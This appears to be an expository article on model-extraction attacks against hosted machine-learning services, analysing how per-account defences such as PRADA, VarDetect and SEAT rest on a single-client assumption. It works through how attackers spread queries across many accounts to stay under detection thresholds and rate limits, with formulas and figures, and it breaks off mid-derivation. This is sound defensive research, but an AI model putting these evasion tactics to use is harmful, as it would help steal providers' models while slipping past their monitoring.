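# The single-client assumption in defences against model theft

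## Copying a model through its query interface, and the assumption of a single client

Many companies that sell the use of a machine-learning model keep the model on their own servers. Customers send inputs through an application programming interface (API), usually for a fee, and get back a label, a score or a piece of text. Model extraction, also called model stealing, means copying such a model by sending it many queries and training another model on the answers. Researchers have proposed many ways to detect or hinder extraction, but many of these defences judge each customer account separately. They work only if the attack comes from one account, or if every account involved can be detected on its own. They rest on the premise, often unstated, that all the queries in an extraction attack come from one client. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) named this the single-client assumption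 in *AI Model Extraction Attacks*.

### How extraction works

Model extraction copies a model through its query interface, without taking the model file. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), a paper on protecting sensitive inputs, distinguishes extraction from plain theft, in which someone breaks into a server and takes the file. An extractor needs no access to the weights, the architecture or the training data, only the ability to query the model repeatedly and get answers specific enough to learn from. Protecting the file is therefore not enough to prevent extraction. Asokan (2025), in *Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses*, lists firewalls and secure hardware as remedies for outright theft, but points out that the query interface still leaks information about the model.

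Tramèr and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), where they attacked models on BigML's and Amazon's commercial services. Some of these models were simple enough that the attackers could use the returned confidence scores to set up equations and solve for the models' parameters.

For deep neural networks that algebra fails, and the attacker has to train a copy instead. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, laid out the general procedure. Call the target model $F$ and the copy, or substitute, $F'$. The attacker collects some starting inputs, sends them to $F$ and records the answers, then picks an architecture and training settings for $F'$ and trains it on the recorded pairs. After that the work goes in rounds. The attacker uses the half-trained copy to generate new inputs, in the more refined attacks ones about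 which the copy is still unsure, sends those to $F$, adds the answers to the pile and trains again. The rounds end, at the latest, when the attacker has used up the query budget $b$. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing*, describe the training step as a minimisation, which in the same symbols reads

$$F' = \arg\min_{f} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, F(x_i)\big), \qquad n \le b,$$

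where $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the inputs sent and the loss $\ell$ measures how far a candidate's answer lies from the target's. With a language model the inputs are prompts and the answers are texts, but the recipe is the same. Nothing in the sum records which account sent which query. As long as $F$ gives every account the same answer, a pair that arrived through the hundredth account trains the copy as well as one that arrived through the first.

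Copying a model mainly saves the attacker money. Asokan lists the costs that a thief avoids: gathering data, labelling it, hiring people who know how to train the model, and the training itself. Once the copy works, the attacker also stops paying for predictions. Some attackers care less about the money than about using the copy to search offline for adversarial examples, inputs with small alterations that make a model misclassify them. They can then use those inputs against the original. Tramèr and colleagues add that copying can also threaten the privacy of the training data.

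Juuti and colleagues give three reasons for an attacker to send few queries: a long run of them invites detection, each may cost money, and realistic inputs can be hard to find. But more answers tend to make a better copy. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) started with a small language model that could solve only 3.5% of a set of school mathematics problems. It gained 7.5 percentage points from 1,000 question-and-answer pairs, 10.4 from 3,000 and 15.9 from 10,000, with answers from a public dataset standing in for those of a live target. Another small model, which already had the skill, gained 9.8 points from 100 pairs and no more from 900, because it had only the answer format left to learn. An attacker who wants to transfer a missing skill therefore has to send thousands of queries, and a per-account defence may be able to detect thousands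 of unusual queries from one account.

Training one model on another's outputs, known as distillation, is also common practice. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes it as "a widely used and legitimate training method", and AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones. Distillation becomes extraction when the owner of the teacher model has not consented. Asokan defines "stealing" by that lack of consent, and suggests that permitted derivation may even become a desirable business model. A defender cannot tell from the queries alone whether the owner has consented.

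### What counts as a client

A threat model is a defender's statement of what an attacker can do, knows and wants. For extraction, Zhao and colleagues base it on the attacker's knowledge (only the model's answers, or also something about its architecture or training data) and on practical limits on queries, computing power and time. They do not include the number of accounts, although they mention elsewhere in the survey that attackers can get around rate limits by distributing their queries. The adversary model in *PRADA* describes the attacker's access and knowledge in some detail but also omits the number of accounts.

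A client is whatever the defender treats as one user, such as an account, an API key or an IP address, but none of these is a person. This is clearest with IP addresses, because internet providers that are short of them put many households behind one. Giotsas and Fayed (2025), writing for the network company Cloudflare in *One IP address, many users*, report that in some cases hundreds or even thousands of users share an address. They found that shared addresses ran into rate limits three times more often than others, even though Cloudflare's software labelled a similar share of their requests as automated (a median of 4.8%, against 4.7% for other addresses). Researchers also have trouble telling users apart. Khilar used public chat records that identify users only by a scrambled IP address, so he had to treat each address as an account and accept that some accounts were several people.

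The opposite mistake, taking one person for many, benefits the attacker. Anthropic reported a single reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Security researchers call one party posing as many independent users a Sybil attack. Douceur (2002) introduced the term in *The Sybil Attack* for peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers share out tasks and rely on one another. He distinguished the entity, or actual participant, from the identity it presents, and proved that without a central authority to certify identities, one entity can always present several, except under unrealistic conditions. For example, if newcomers have to prove themselves one at a time, a single machine can pass the test repeatedly and register as many identities as it likes.

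A company that sells access to a model is not quite in that position, since it can act as the authority and require a payment card or a phone number. But it then depends on banks and telephone companies to keep cards and numbers scarce. Douceur warned that systems relying on this kind of implicit certification should be "acutely mindful" of that reliance, because a change elsewhere can undermine them. False identities also do a different kind of damage in extraction, where they spread the evidence across accounts until no single account holds enough of it, than in a peer-to-peer network, where they accumulate control of a large share of the system.

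### The assumption written out

How much the thinning matters depends on what a defence stores. A stateless defence assesses each query alone, whereas a stateful one also uses the queries that came before it. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) argues for stateful defences against the search for adversarial examples, in which an attacker sends many slightly different versions of one image until the classifier errs. The series of near-duplicates looks odd even if no single image does. Extraction detectors such as PRADA rely on similar reasoning but look for other patterns.

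A stateless defence does not need to know which client sent a query. *FlowGuard* (2026), a filter for the intrusion detectors of energy systems, scores each query by its content, and its planned tests use one attacking client and then 100. The designer of a stateful defence has to decide whether to keep one store of past queries for all clients or a separate one for each, and choosing separate stores introduces the single-client assumption.

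Schwarzer and colleagues put it in symbols. Extraction needs a set of queries $Q = \{q_1, \dots, q_K\}$. The detector $D$ receives only $Q_c$, the part of $Q$ that client $c$ sent, computes a score $M(Q_c)$ and compares it with a threshold $\tau$:

$$D(Q_c) = \begin{cases} 1 \ \text{(alarm)} & \text{if } M(Q_c) > \tau \\ 0 \ \text{(benign)} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If one client sends everything, then $Q_c = Q$ and the detector has all the evidence there is. Now let the attacker split $Q$ into separate parts for $N$ clients, so that

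$$Q = \bigcup_{i=1}^{N} Q_{c_i} \quad \text{with} \quad |Q_{c_i}| < \epsilon \ \text{ for every } i,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the smallest number of queries for which the score has any statistical meaning. Every client now falls under "otherwise". The detector has not cleared these clients. It has never computed their scores, and the rule has no third outcome for that case.

PRADA measures the distances between a client's inputs and tests whether they follow the bell curve that Juuti and colleagues expect of ordinary use. The test starts only after about 100 queries because it needs a large enough sample. One attack that Juuti and colleagues tried on a handwritten-digit recogniser used 1,600 queries, all from one client, and PRADA raised the alarm after 120. If seventeen clients split those queries evenly, each would send at most 95, and the test would never start. Juuti and colleagues concede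 in their discussion that an attacker with enough clients can circumvent PRADA, and Schwarzer and colleagues later confirmed this in a simulation with 400 clients.

Debenedetti and colleagues had already made this observation about the whole field in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023), where they wrote that no extraction detector to that date pooled queries across users and that all of them were therefore open to Sybil attacks. Schwarzer and colleagues added the name and a formal condition. They call the assumption "fundamentally invalid", but their condition covers only detectors that need a minimum sample. A detector without a minimum could still flag a handful of queries if they were strange enough, and splitting queries across clients would help against it only to the extent that it brought each client's score below $\tau$.

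### Three versions of the assumption

Defenders make the single-client assumption in different forms. The simplest is that the attacker has one identity. PRADA's detection rule assumes this, because Juuti and colleagues define it on the stream of queries from a single client. The assumption can hold for a model sealed inside a phone or a car, which may serve only one client, and Juuti and colleagues remark that blocking the attacker would work well there. The assumption is much harder to justify for a public service, where anyone can open a second account.

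A more careful version of the argument allows the attacker several accounts but holds that each would still be detectable. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (2023) makes this argument for encoders, models that turn an input into a list of numbers representing it. B4B transforms those numbers differently for each account, so the attacker must work out how to map one account's answers onto another's before combining them. Working out the mapping takes extra queries on overlapping inputs. These widen the range of inputs that each account covers, which triggers B4B's defence against single users. The argument depends on the transformation, however. If every account gets the same label for the same image, the attacker needs no mapping, and each account can send a small, unremarkable share of the queries.

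Chen and colleagues reasoned that attackers can open as many accounts as they wish, but that each account requires resources such as a valid credit card or phone number. They therefore measured success by the number of accounts an attacker must go through. Using a similar measure for extraction, *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that the SEAT detector can force an attacker to create up to 65 accounts to steal one model. Whether that would deter an attacker depends on the price of an account and the value of the model, which the count doesn't include.

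Chen and colleagues' measure of an attack's difficulty also assumes that the attacker uses accounts one after another. Their scheme keeps a separate history for each user and cancels the account when it detects an attack, so the attacker has to open a new one, and they measure difficulty by the number of detections. An attacker who used many accounts at once, each with too few similar queries to set off the detector, might never be detected, and the measure would then not count those accounts. This probably explains why later papers describe the scheme in opposite ways, both fairly. *Blacklight* (2020), which presents another detector of adversarial examples, says that Chen and colleagues considered attackers with multiple accounts, while *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) lists access to multiple accounts as a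 way to bypass the scheme.

Defenders also differ in how openly they make the assumption. Chen and colleagues state it in their threat model, whereas readers of PRADA have to infer it from the design until the discussion near the end. In other cases the assumption belongs to the test and not necessarily to the defence. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022), which concerns attempts to make a model perform a task its owner never intended, treats all the attacker's queries as coming from one user "for simplicity", but acknowledges that a real attacker would have to change accounts. Splitting an attack across accounts will break a detector that needs one client's full history. If the detector was merely tested with one client, it may or may not survive a split, and further tests are needed to find out. Designers did have an alternative to assuming a single client. The threat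 model in *Blacklight* already gave the attacker many accounts and IP addresses, because measurement studies had found such attackers to be common online.

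## Rate limits, account blocks and query-pattern detectors: what they count per account, and why

A rate limit caps the number of queries that one account may send in a given time. It is the simplest defence that depends on identity, and division is enough to show what it does to extraction. Suppose an attack needs $K$ queries and the provider allows $r$ queries per account per day. An attacker with $N$ accounts can finish in $t$ days if

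$$N \times t \ge \frac{K}{r}.$$

Khilar's small model gained 15.9 points from 10,000 answers. If each account is limited to 100 queries a day, the right-hand side is 100, so collecting that many answers takes one account 100 days, ten accounts ten days and a hundred accounts one day. A designer who assumes a single client sets $N = 1$ and calculates a delay of more than three months, but an attacker who can register freely can shorten that delay by opening more accounts.

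Real limits have to leave room for large customers, so they can be far looser than this. Chen and colleagues report that in 2019 Google's image-recognition service allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute. At that rate, one account could collect 10,000 answers in under six minutes. It could also make the 102,400 queries used in the longest attacks that Juuti and colleagues ran against their digit recogniser in 57 minutes. A provider could halve the limit, but that would also halve what the busiest honest customer can do, and an attacker would only have to double the number of accounts to keep the same rate.

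Rashid and Such (2023), in *MalProtect*, a defence for malware classifiers, expect any real deployment to have basic rate limits and argue that these make it less practical to train a substitute model. But their threat model gives the attacker several accounts and IP addresses, so a per-account limit restricts that attacker only as much as the inequality allows.

### What a ban leaves behind

A ban is harsher than a rate limit but comes later, because the provider has to notice the attack first. By then the attacker has all the answers the account has received, and keeps them after the provider closes the account.

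The answers an attacker receives before a ban can be very useful. Juuti and colleagues trained copies of their digit recogniser on only 100 real images, ten for each digit, and the copies scored 82.9% for agreement with the original on fresh test images. Their strongest attack then added more than 100,000 synthetic queries and raised the score to 97.9%. PRADA detected the attack after 130 or 140 queries, depending on its setting. A ban at that point would have prevented the 15-point gain but left the attacker with a copy that scored about 83%. On a harder model, which recognised traffic signs, the same two scores were 32.0% and 47.6%, so an early ban would have left the attacker with a poor copy, although the full attack did not produce a good one either.

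A banned attacker can also open another account and carry on. The old answers still train the copy, and the new account starts with an empty history, so a per-account detector has to gather its evidence again. Because a detector's score has no statistical meaning below the minimum sample $\epsilon$, every new account can collect roughly $\epsilon$ answers before the detector can react. Even a flawless detector that banned each account at the first possible moment would therefore act as a lifetime quota of about $\epsilon$ answers per account, and the attacker would need about $K/\epsilon$ accounts. With $\epsilon = 100$ and $K = 10{,}000$, that is 100 accounts, the same number as for the rate limit, except that the attacker can no longer reduce it by waiting.

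The timing of a ban also gives information away. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker could watch which accounts the provider cancels and slowly work out which images the detector treats as similar. They suggest hiding this by cancelling an account only when its query count reaches a power of two. Direct attacks might then need only half as many accounts, because each account stays open longer. Cancelling on a finer schedule would give the attacker at most 10% more queries. Chen and colleagues had adversarial examples in mind, where extra queries mean extra attempts, but in extraction every query answered during the delay gives the attacker another training pair.

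### PRADA step by step

Rate limits count queries regardless of their content, whereas PRADA looks at how a client's queries relate to one another. Juuti and colleagues started from the fact that the distance between two random points in a bounded space, such as a cube, almost follows a normal distribution. They expected an ordinary client's inputs to behave in much the same way. An extraction attack of the kind they studied mixes real images with synthetic ones, which the attacker places at a controlled distance from earlier images to probe the model. Those distances cluster around a few values, so the distribution departs from normal.

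For each client, PRADA keeps a separate set $G_c$ of earlier inputs for every class $c$ that the model can return. When a new input $x$ arrives and the model assigns it to class $c$, PRADA computes the distance to the nearest stored input of that class:

$$d_{\min}(x) = \min_{y \in G_c} \lVert x - y \rVert_2 .$$

For images, this is the Euclidean distance between pixel values, and other kinds of data need another measure. The result goes onto a list $D$, which holds the client's distances for all classes. The first input of a class has no neighbour yet, so it adds nothing to the list.

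PRADA stores an input $x$ in $G_c$ only if $d_{\min}(x)$ exceeds a threshold $T_c$, set at the mean minus one standard deviation of the distances recorded for the inputs already in the set. The threshold can rise but never fall. Near-repeats of an earlier image therefore take up no memory, although their distances still count.

Once $D$ holds more than 100 distances, the test begins. PRADA drops values more than three standard deviations from the mean and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic on the $n$ that remain:

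$$W = \frac{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, d_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (d_i - \bar d)^2}.$$

Here $d_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest distance, $\bar d$ is the mean, and the constants $a_i$ are derived from the expected values of a sorted sample from a normal distribution. $W$ lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means the distances fit a normal distribution poorly. PRADA repeats the test with every further query and reports an attack if $W$ falls below a threshold $\delta$. Juuti and colleagues tried two other normality tests and chose this one because it separated benign from adversarial queries most widely.

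The detector keeps separate stored inputs, thresholds $T_c$ and a list of distances for each client, and does not share them between clients.

None of these steps uses the timing of queries, though some later descriptions say otherwise. Schwarzer and colleagues write that PRADA analyses the "intervals between successive requests", and one reason they give for sending queries from many clients in turn is that it lengthens the time between two requests from the same client. Longer gaps would not help against PRADA, because an attacker who sent one query a day would set off the alarm at the same point as one who sent the same queries at a hundred a second. Schwarzer and colleagues also give the reason that does apply, which is that each client stays below the minimum sample.

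### How well PRADA worked with one client

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on the digit and traffic-sign models with four attacks, each sent from one client. Two were earlier attacks. Tramèr and colleagues' attack starts with random inputs, then searches along lines between them for the borders between classes. Papernot and colleagues' attack moves real images by small fixed steps. Juuti and colleagues designed the other two attacks. One takes larger steps towards randomly chosen classes, and the other randomly shifts the colours of an image. The table shows how many queries each attack had made when PRADA raised the alarm.

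| Model and threshold $\delta$ | False-alarm rate | Line search | Small fixed steps | Random-class steps | Colour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.96 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | not run |
| Traffic signs, 0.87 | 0.0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Traffic signs, 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 480 |
| Traffic signs, 0.94 | 0.1%, one scenario left out | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

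Most alarms came soon after the attacker switched from natural or random inputs to constructed ones. The line search took longest to detect because the first quarter of its inputs are random, and random inputs fit the bell curve well.

In their abstract, Juuti and colleagues claim full detection and no false alarms "on all prior model extraction attacks", and the table supports this for the two earlier attacks. PRADA did less well against the new ones. At the threshold that produced no false alarms on traffic signs, it missed the random-class attack altogether. Raising the threshold to 0.94 caught that attack, but PRADA then often raised false alarms on an innocent client, a car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. The false-alarm rate of 0.1% excludes that scenario. Juuti and colleagues concede that PRADA may not be reliable enough for every setting.

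Juuti and colleagues also estimated how many extra queries an attacker with one account and full knowledge of the algorithm and its threshold would need to evade the test. These extra queries, called cover traffic, serve only to restore the bell curve of distances between queries. The attack with 1,600 queries on the digit model needed 14,274 extra ones, and across all the cases the overhead was three to ten times the original number. These figures are lower bounds, because the researchers calculated which distances would be needed without producing images to match, and four methods they tried for producing such images failed.

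PRADA does not estimate how many accounts an attacker would need to hide this attack. An attacker with a single account, the case PRADA assumes, needs almost ten times the traffic to hide it, whereas splitting it across seventeen accounts would keep each one below the minimum sample with no extra queries.

Some attackers do not need the extra accounts. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA is insensitive to KnockoffNets, an attack that queries the model with ordinary images from an unrelated collection, and to attacks that generate all their inputs without any real data. PRADA looks for distances that the attacker has manipulated, and ordinary images need not have any. A detector may therefore miss an attack for reasons unrelated to the single-client assumption.

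### Later detectors and the count of accounts

VarDetect took on the attack with unrelated images. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, state their assumption plainly: for the purposes of the paper, each user is a single account that one individual uses. VarDetect keeps that account's latest 100 queries in a queue. A neural network turns each image into a list of 32 numbers, after training that pushes images from the protected model's own training set into one region and noisy versions of them into another. VarDetect then compares the queue $A$ with the training images $B$ through the maximum mean discrepancy,

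$$\mathrm{MMD}(A,B) = \left\lVert \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\phi(a) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\phi(b) \right\rVert ,$$

where $\phi$ maps the numbers into a space in which collections with different distributions have different averages. A large value means that the account's queries do not look like the data the model was built for.

Pal and colleagues tested VarDetect on three image classifiers. With a threshold of 0.5, it let ordinary users through, including those whose images belonged to related classes the model had never seen, and flagged attackers who used synthetic inputs, altered images or unrelated photographs. VarDetect starts checking only when the queue is full, so it cannot stop an account from getting its first hundred answers. PRADA has much the same limitation.

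Pal and colleagues also say they do not raise an alarm over single odd queries because such alarms could swamp a security team, honest users occasionally send odd queries, and one outlier poses no extraction threat. The last reason holds only for an attacker with one account. A thousand accounts sending a few outliers each would be a threat, and VarDetect would have no record linking them.

The detector by Chen and colleagues targets searches for adversarial examples, not extraction, but its figures are the clearest example of how a minimum sample determines how many accounts an attacker needs. A network trained to place similar-looking images close together encodes each of a user's queries as 256 numbers. For every new query, the detector averages the distance to the 50 nearest queries in that user's history, and if the average falls below a threshold, the provider cancels the account. Chen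 and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary training images, sent in random order, would trip it.

One standard attack needed 14,720 queries on average to produce a single adversarial image and triggered 288 detections. Another needed 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377. Both were detected about once every 51 queries, which is close to the maximum possible rate, because the detector needs 50 neighbours before it can flag a query and empties the history after each detection.

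The figure of 288 accounts is therefore roughly the number of queries divided by the minimum sample. An attacker who stopped using each account after 50 queries would need only about 295, and the provider would never cancel any of them. If the detector stores queries only for a fixed time, the attacker could reuse those accounts in another attack once their histories had expired, whereas an attacker who gets caught needs new accounts for each attack.

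Disguising the queries reduced the number further. The most effective attack Chen and colleagues found used a second neural network to disguise each image from the detector, and needed 13,400 queries and 97 accounts. They then estimated what the same attack would cost from a single account that was never detected. If the provider stored each user's last 10,000 queries, the attacker would have to send 10,000 random queries to clear the history each time the account was about to be detected. This would take about 970,000 queries and cost about $1,500 at Google's price at the time of $1.50 per thousand, compared with about $20 for an attack on an undefended model. An attacker with 97 accounts would not need the random queries, and would pay about $20 for queries plus the cost of the accounts.

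Chen and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting that future work try stateful detection on extraction and strengthen the encoder through adversarial training, which means training it on inputs made to fool it. Zhang, Chen and Wagner (2021) did both in *SEAT* (Wagner had also worked on the earlier detector). According to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), SEAT is based on the idea that extraction queries often differ from benign ones in how similar they are to each other. SEAT also expresses its strength in accounts, and it is the source of the figure of up to 65 accounts for one stolen model.

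This measure is more useful than the one in PRADA's table, which stops at the first alarm and so doesn't cover what happens when the attacker returns with another account.

The minimum sample is partly a matter of choice. Chen and colleagues chose 50 neighbours because the distance an attacker must keep between queries rose quickly up to about that number and then levelled off. With fewer neighbours, the detector could have fired sooner but would have been easier to evade. VarDetect requires 100 queries, although it calculates its discrepancy from repeated random draws of 20. Designers could let each account make fewer queries before checking begins, probably with more false alarms, but they could not check from the first query without giving up the use of query history.

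### A monitor that looked for colluding users

*Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) predates all these detectors, yet it defines the adversary as either one user or several colluding ones. Its monitor runs in the provider's cloud and estimates how much of a model any $k$ of its $N$ users could reconstruct together.

It works on decision trees, models that reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no splits. The monitor trains a tree of its own on all the queries and answers of a group of users $U$. It then runs a validation set $V$ through that tree. Each end point, or leaf, $l$ of the tree receives a portion $V_l$ of the set, and the monitor measures how far the tree has reduced the uncertainty about the correct labels:

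$$IG(U) = H(V) - \sum_{l} \frac{|V_l|}{|V|}\, H(V_l).$$

$H$ is entropy, which is zero when all the labels in a set are the same and grows as they become more mixed. Dividing $IG(U)$ by the same quantity for the owner's tree gives the group's "extraction status" as a percentage. The owner gets a warning if this percentage passes a limit they have chosen.

Searching every group of users is difficult because 1,000 users can form about eight trillion groups of five. Kesarwani and colleagues instead use a greedy search, which finds the user who has learned most, then the user who adds most to the first, and so on. Finding five users out of 1,000 this way takes just under 5,000 trees. This search may miss the best group, for instance when its members each know little but complement each other perfectly, and a careful attacker would divide the work that way.

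A second method saves memory by storing, for each leaf of the owner's tree, only the lowest and highest values a user has tried for each feature. These limits form a box, and the monitor compares the volume of a user's boxes with the volume of the regions they lie in. It can merge the boxes of several users without going back to their queries. The method requires numerical features and an interface that reveals which leaf a query has reached.

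In one test, ten users attacked a decision tree at the same time. After each had sent 1,000 queries, the monitor put the extraction status at 28% for the best-informed user, 51% for the best three combined and 69% for the best five combined. A monitor that assessed each user separately would have reported 28%, less than half of what five users had extracted by pooling their answers.

The claim that defences ignored colluding users therefore needs qualifying. Like the work of Kesarwani and colleagues, *FDINet* (2023) addresses collusion. It builds on the observation that queries from the same extraction strategy distort a model's internal features in similar ways, and reports identifying colluding adversaries with over 91% accuracy.

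The 2017 exception is narrower than it sounds. Kesarwani and colleagues tested only decision trees and left neural networks to future work. All ten users in their ten-user test were attackers, so it gives no false-alarm rate. The monitor computes what a group would know if its members shared their answers, but it doesn't show whether they do. Five busy, unconnected customers may also cover most of a model between them. The number makes sense as a measure of how exposed a model is, but a provider could hardly use it to justify banning anyone.

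### Why designers judge accounts separately

Most later designers still kept one query history per account. Rashid and Such compared six earlier defences against extraction and adversarial examples. Four store past queries, and three of those, including PRADA and the detector by Chen and colleagues, store them per account. Designers seldom defend this choice at length in their papers, so readers have to infer some of the reasons from the designs.

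One is statistical. A detector needs an idea of normal behaviour, and Juuti and colleagues expect the queries of "a given client" to follow a natural and consistent pattern. In a pool of all clients, an attack may be too small a part of the traffic to shift the overall pattern. With VarDetect's measure the effect is easy to calculate. Let attack queries make up a share $\alpha$ of the pool, and let the rest match the training data. The average of the pool then moves only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the average of the attack, so that

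$$\mathrm{MMD}_{\text{pool}} = \alpha \cdot \mathrm{MMD}_{\text{attack}}.$$

With the settings that Pal and colleagues used, the discrepancy cannot exceed about 3.2. At their threshold of 0.5, a version of VarDetect that pooled all traffic would therefore miss every attack that made up less than about 16% of that traffic, however unusual its queries were. On a busy service, almost any attack would fall below that share.

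Dilution is a problem for detectors that use averages. A detector that searches a shared history for near matches, as Blacklight does, still finds two similar images among a million others. This method is better suited to detecting searches for adversarial examples than extraction with varied natural images, which may include no close matches.

The per-account baseline is also less reliable than it looks. PRADA applies one threshold to every client of a model, but an honest client can break the expected pattern, as in the example of the approaching car.

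Keeping a separate history for each account also shows the provider which account to act against. VarDetect's alarm points the security team to one user and that user's activity, and in Chen and colleagues' defence, the provider cancels the account. An alarm based on pooled queries may show that an attack is in progress but not which accounts to close. Rashid and Such pool all users' queries because of Sybil attacks, and score the recent history as a whole before the model answers the latest query. This can block the answer, but it does not by itself identify the attacker's accounts.

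Juuti and colleagues estimate that PRADA needs 1 to 30 megabytes for a client who sends 6,000 images, depending on image size, and a few gigabytes for a few hundred clients, which they consider reasonable. At 30 megabytes each, a million such clients would need 30 terabytes. Chen and colleagues store short encodings instead of images, and estimate that a user who continuously sends 1,800 queries a minute would cost at most 14 cents a month.

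These calculations show that storing per-account histories is practical, but a shared history of the same queries would take up the same space. A per-account detector makes fewer comparisons, because it checks each new query against only one user's history. A shared detector has to search every user's history, which calls for a fast index or compact fingerprints.

The way detectors are tested also encourages counting per account. The standard image collections contain only pictures and labels, so researchers have to invent the users. Juuti and colleagues created each of their 30 benign clients by drawing 6,000 images at random from one collection, and they sent every attack from a single further client. Such a set-up treats an attack and a client as the same thing. Detection speed is usually measured as the number of queries before the alarm, which also assumes a single stream of queries.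 To test colluding accounts, researchers must also decide how many there are, how they share the work and what the innocent users around them are doing. For years no common benchmark required those decisions.

Of the reasons to count per account, privacy has the best experimental support. Chen and colleagues argued for storing encodings of users' images rather than the images themselves, partly because keeping the images longer than necessary creates a risk. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti and colleagues found a different danger, which arises only when users share a log. They examined Blacklight, which stores fingerprints of all users' queries and rejects a new query that closely resembles an earlier one. Someone whose picture is rejected therefore learns that somebody else has probably submitted it, or something very like it, before.

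To measure the leak, Debenedetti and colleagues sent 1,000 small photographs to a protected model as if they came from ordinary users. Then, acting as an attacker, they submitted those photographs along with 1,000 others and used the rejections to guess which ones the model had received before. All 2,000 guesses were correct. This would have been impossible without the filter, because a classifier alone keeps no record of past queries. A filter with a separate history for each user would not leak in this way either, because one user's uploads would not affect another's answers.

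The snoop must already have the picture, so the method can confirm a suspicion but cannot reveal an unknown image. That can still be serious if the picture is a medical scan or a confidential document. The experiment also concerned a filter against adversarial examples rather than model extraction. A shared extraction detector would leak as clearly only if a match with a single earlier query changed its visible behaviour. A detector that computed a statistic over thousands of queries, or alerted staff without refusing anything, should leak much less, although it would be slower to stop an attack. The trade-off between catching colluding accounts and keeping users' queries separate is therefore greatest for detectors that respond immediately.

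Another option is to examine each image alone, without keeping users' query histories, as *SAME* (2023) does. It hides part of the image, has a network trained on the protected model's own data fill in the gap, and uses the reconstruction to help compute an anomaly score. Splitting an attack across accounts does not change any image's score. But the difficulty that Pal and colleagues described returns. Honest users send odd images too, and without a history a detector cannot distinguish a customer's single odd image from one of many in an attack.

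## Defences that alter the answers or raise their price

A provider that cannot tell which accounts belong together can still make its answers less useful to a thief. Output perturbation makes the answers less precise or slightly wrong, so that a copy trained on them performs poorly. Most of these defences protect classifiers that return a score for every class, because a copy learns more from the scores than from the label alone. The mildest form is rounding. *QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025; a different group from Chen, Carlini and Wagner) gives an example in which a model computes scores of 0.14, 0.46, 0.31 and 0.09 for four classes, and the customer sees 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Stronger forms use errors chosen to mislead a copy's training.

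Some defences apply the same change to every client, so they do not need the single-client assumption. Others adapt the change to an account's history, so they must handle attackers who open more accounts.

### The same change for every account

A copy learns in small steps, and each answer determines the direction of a step. In prediction poisoning, which Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz proposed in 2020, the provider returns false scores chosen to turn each step as far as possible from the direction the true scores would give. ModelGuard, by Tang and colleagues (2024), searches for the scores that would most increase the copy's training error, within a set limit on how much the scores can change. Kariyappa and Qureshi's adaptive misinformation (2020) gives unaltered answers to inputs that resemble the model's training data and misleading ones to unusual inputs.

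Neither these rules nor FlowGuard's filter use the client's identity. If the answer to an input $x$ is always $A(x)$, an attacker collects the same training pairs with a hundred accounts as with one, and so gains nothing by splitting the queries. But these defences have other weaknesses, which an attacker can exploit with a single account. Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested all three, along with their own QUEEN, on a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The attacker sent 50,000 queries and used the answers in several ways. The table shows the accuracy of the resulting copies.

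| How the attacker used the answers | No defence | Prediction poisoning | Adaptive misinformation | ModelGuard | QUEEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As returned | 87.4% | 84.6% | 83.2% | 74.9% | 10.0% |
| Top label only | 83.8% | 83.8% | 82.1% | 83.8% | 81.2% |
| After statistical repair of the scores | 87.4% | 87.2% | 86.9% | 85.2% | 84.2% |
| *Accuracy of the protected model itself* | 92.7% | 92.7% | 90.2% | 92.7% | 90.0% |

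Prediction poisoning and ModelGuard, as set up here, did not change the class with the highest score, so honest customers lost no accuracy. For the same reason, an attacker who kept only the top label got a copy that reached 83.8% with or without the defence. Estimating the original scores worked a little better, and against ModelGuard it produced a copy only about two points worse than one made from an undefended model.

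A provider can make the copy less accurate by returning wrong top labels, but some honest customers will then receive them too. The strength of such a defence therefore depends on how much accuracy the provider is willing to give up. In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) count MISLEADER, a 2025 defence built on ensembles of distilled models, among the designs that typically make the service worse for legitimate users.

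Adaptive misinformation limits this damage by assuming that attackers send unusual inputs. Whether they do depends on the images they have. In a comparison in *D-ADD*, an attacker copied a flower classifier by sending it photographs of indoor scenes, and adaptive misinformation cut the copy's accuracy from 82.4% to 27.2%. When the target was a classifier of 100 kinds of object and the attacker had photographs similar to those it was meant to classify, the copy's accuracy was 51.0% with the defence and 49.3% without it.

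### What averaging does to noise

Random changes to the answers raise a further problem, because an attacker can ask the same question repeatedly and average the replies. Suppose the model's true score for some class is $F(x)$. The defence adds a fixed error $b(x)$, which depends only on the question, and a random error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, drawn independently for every reply. After $m$ replies, the expected squared error of the average is

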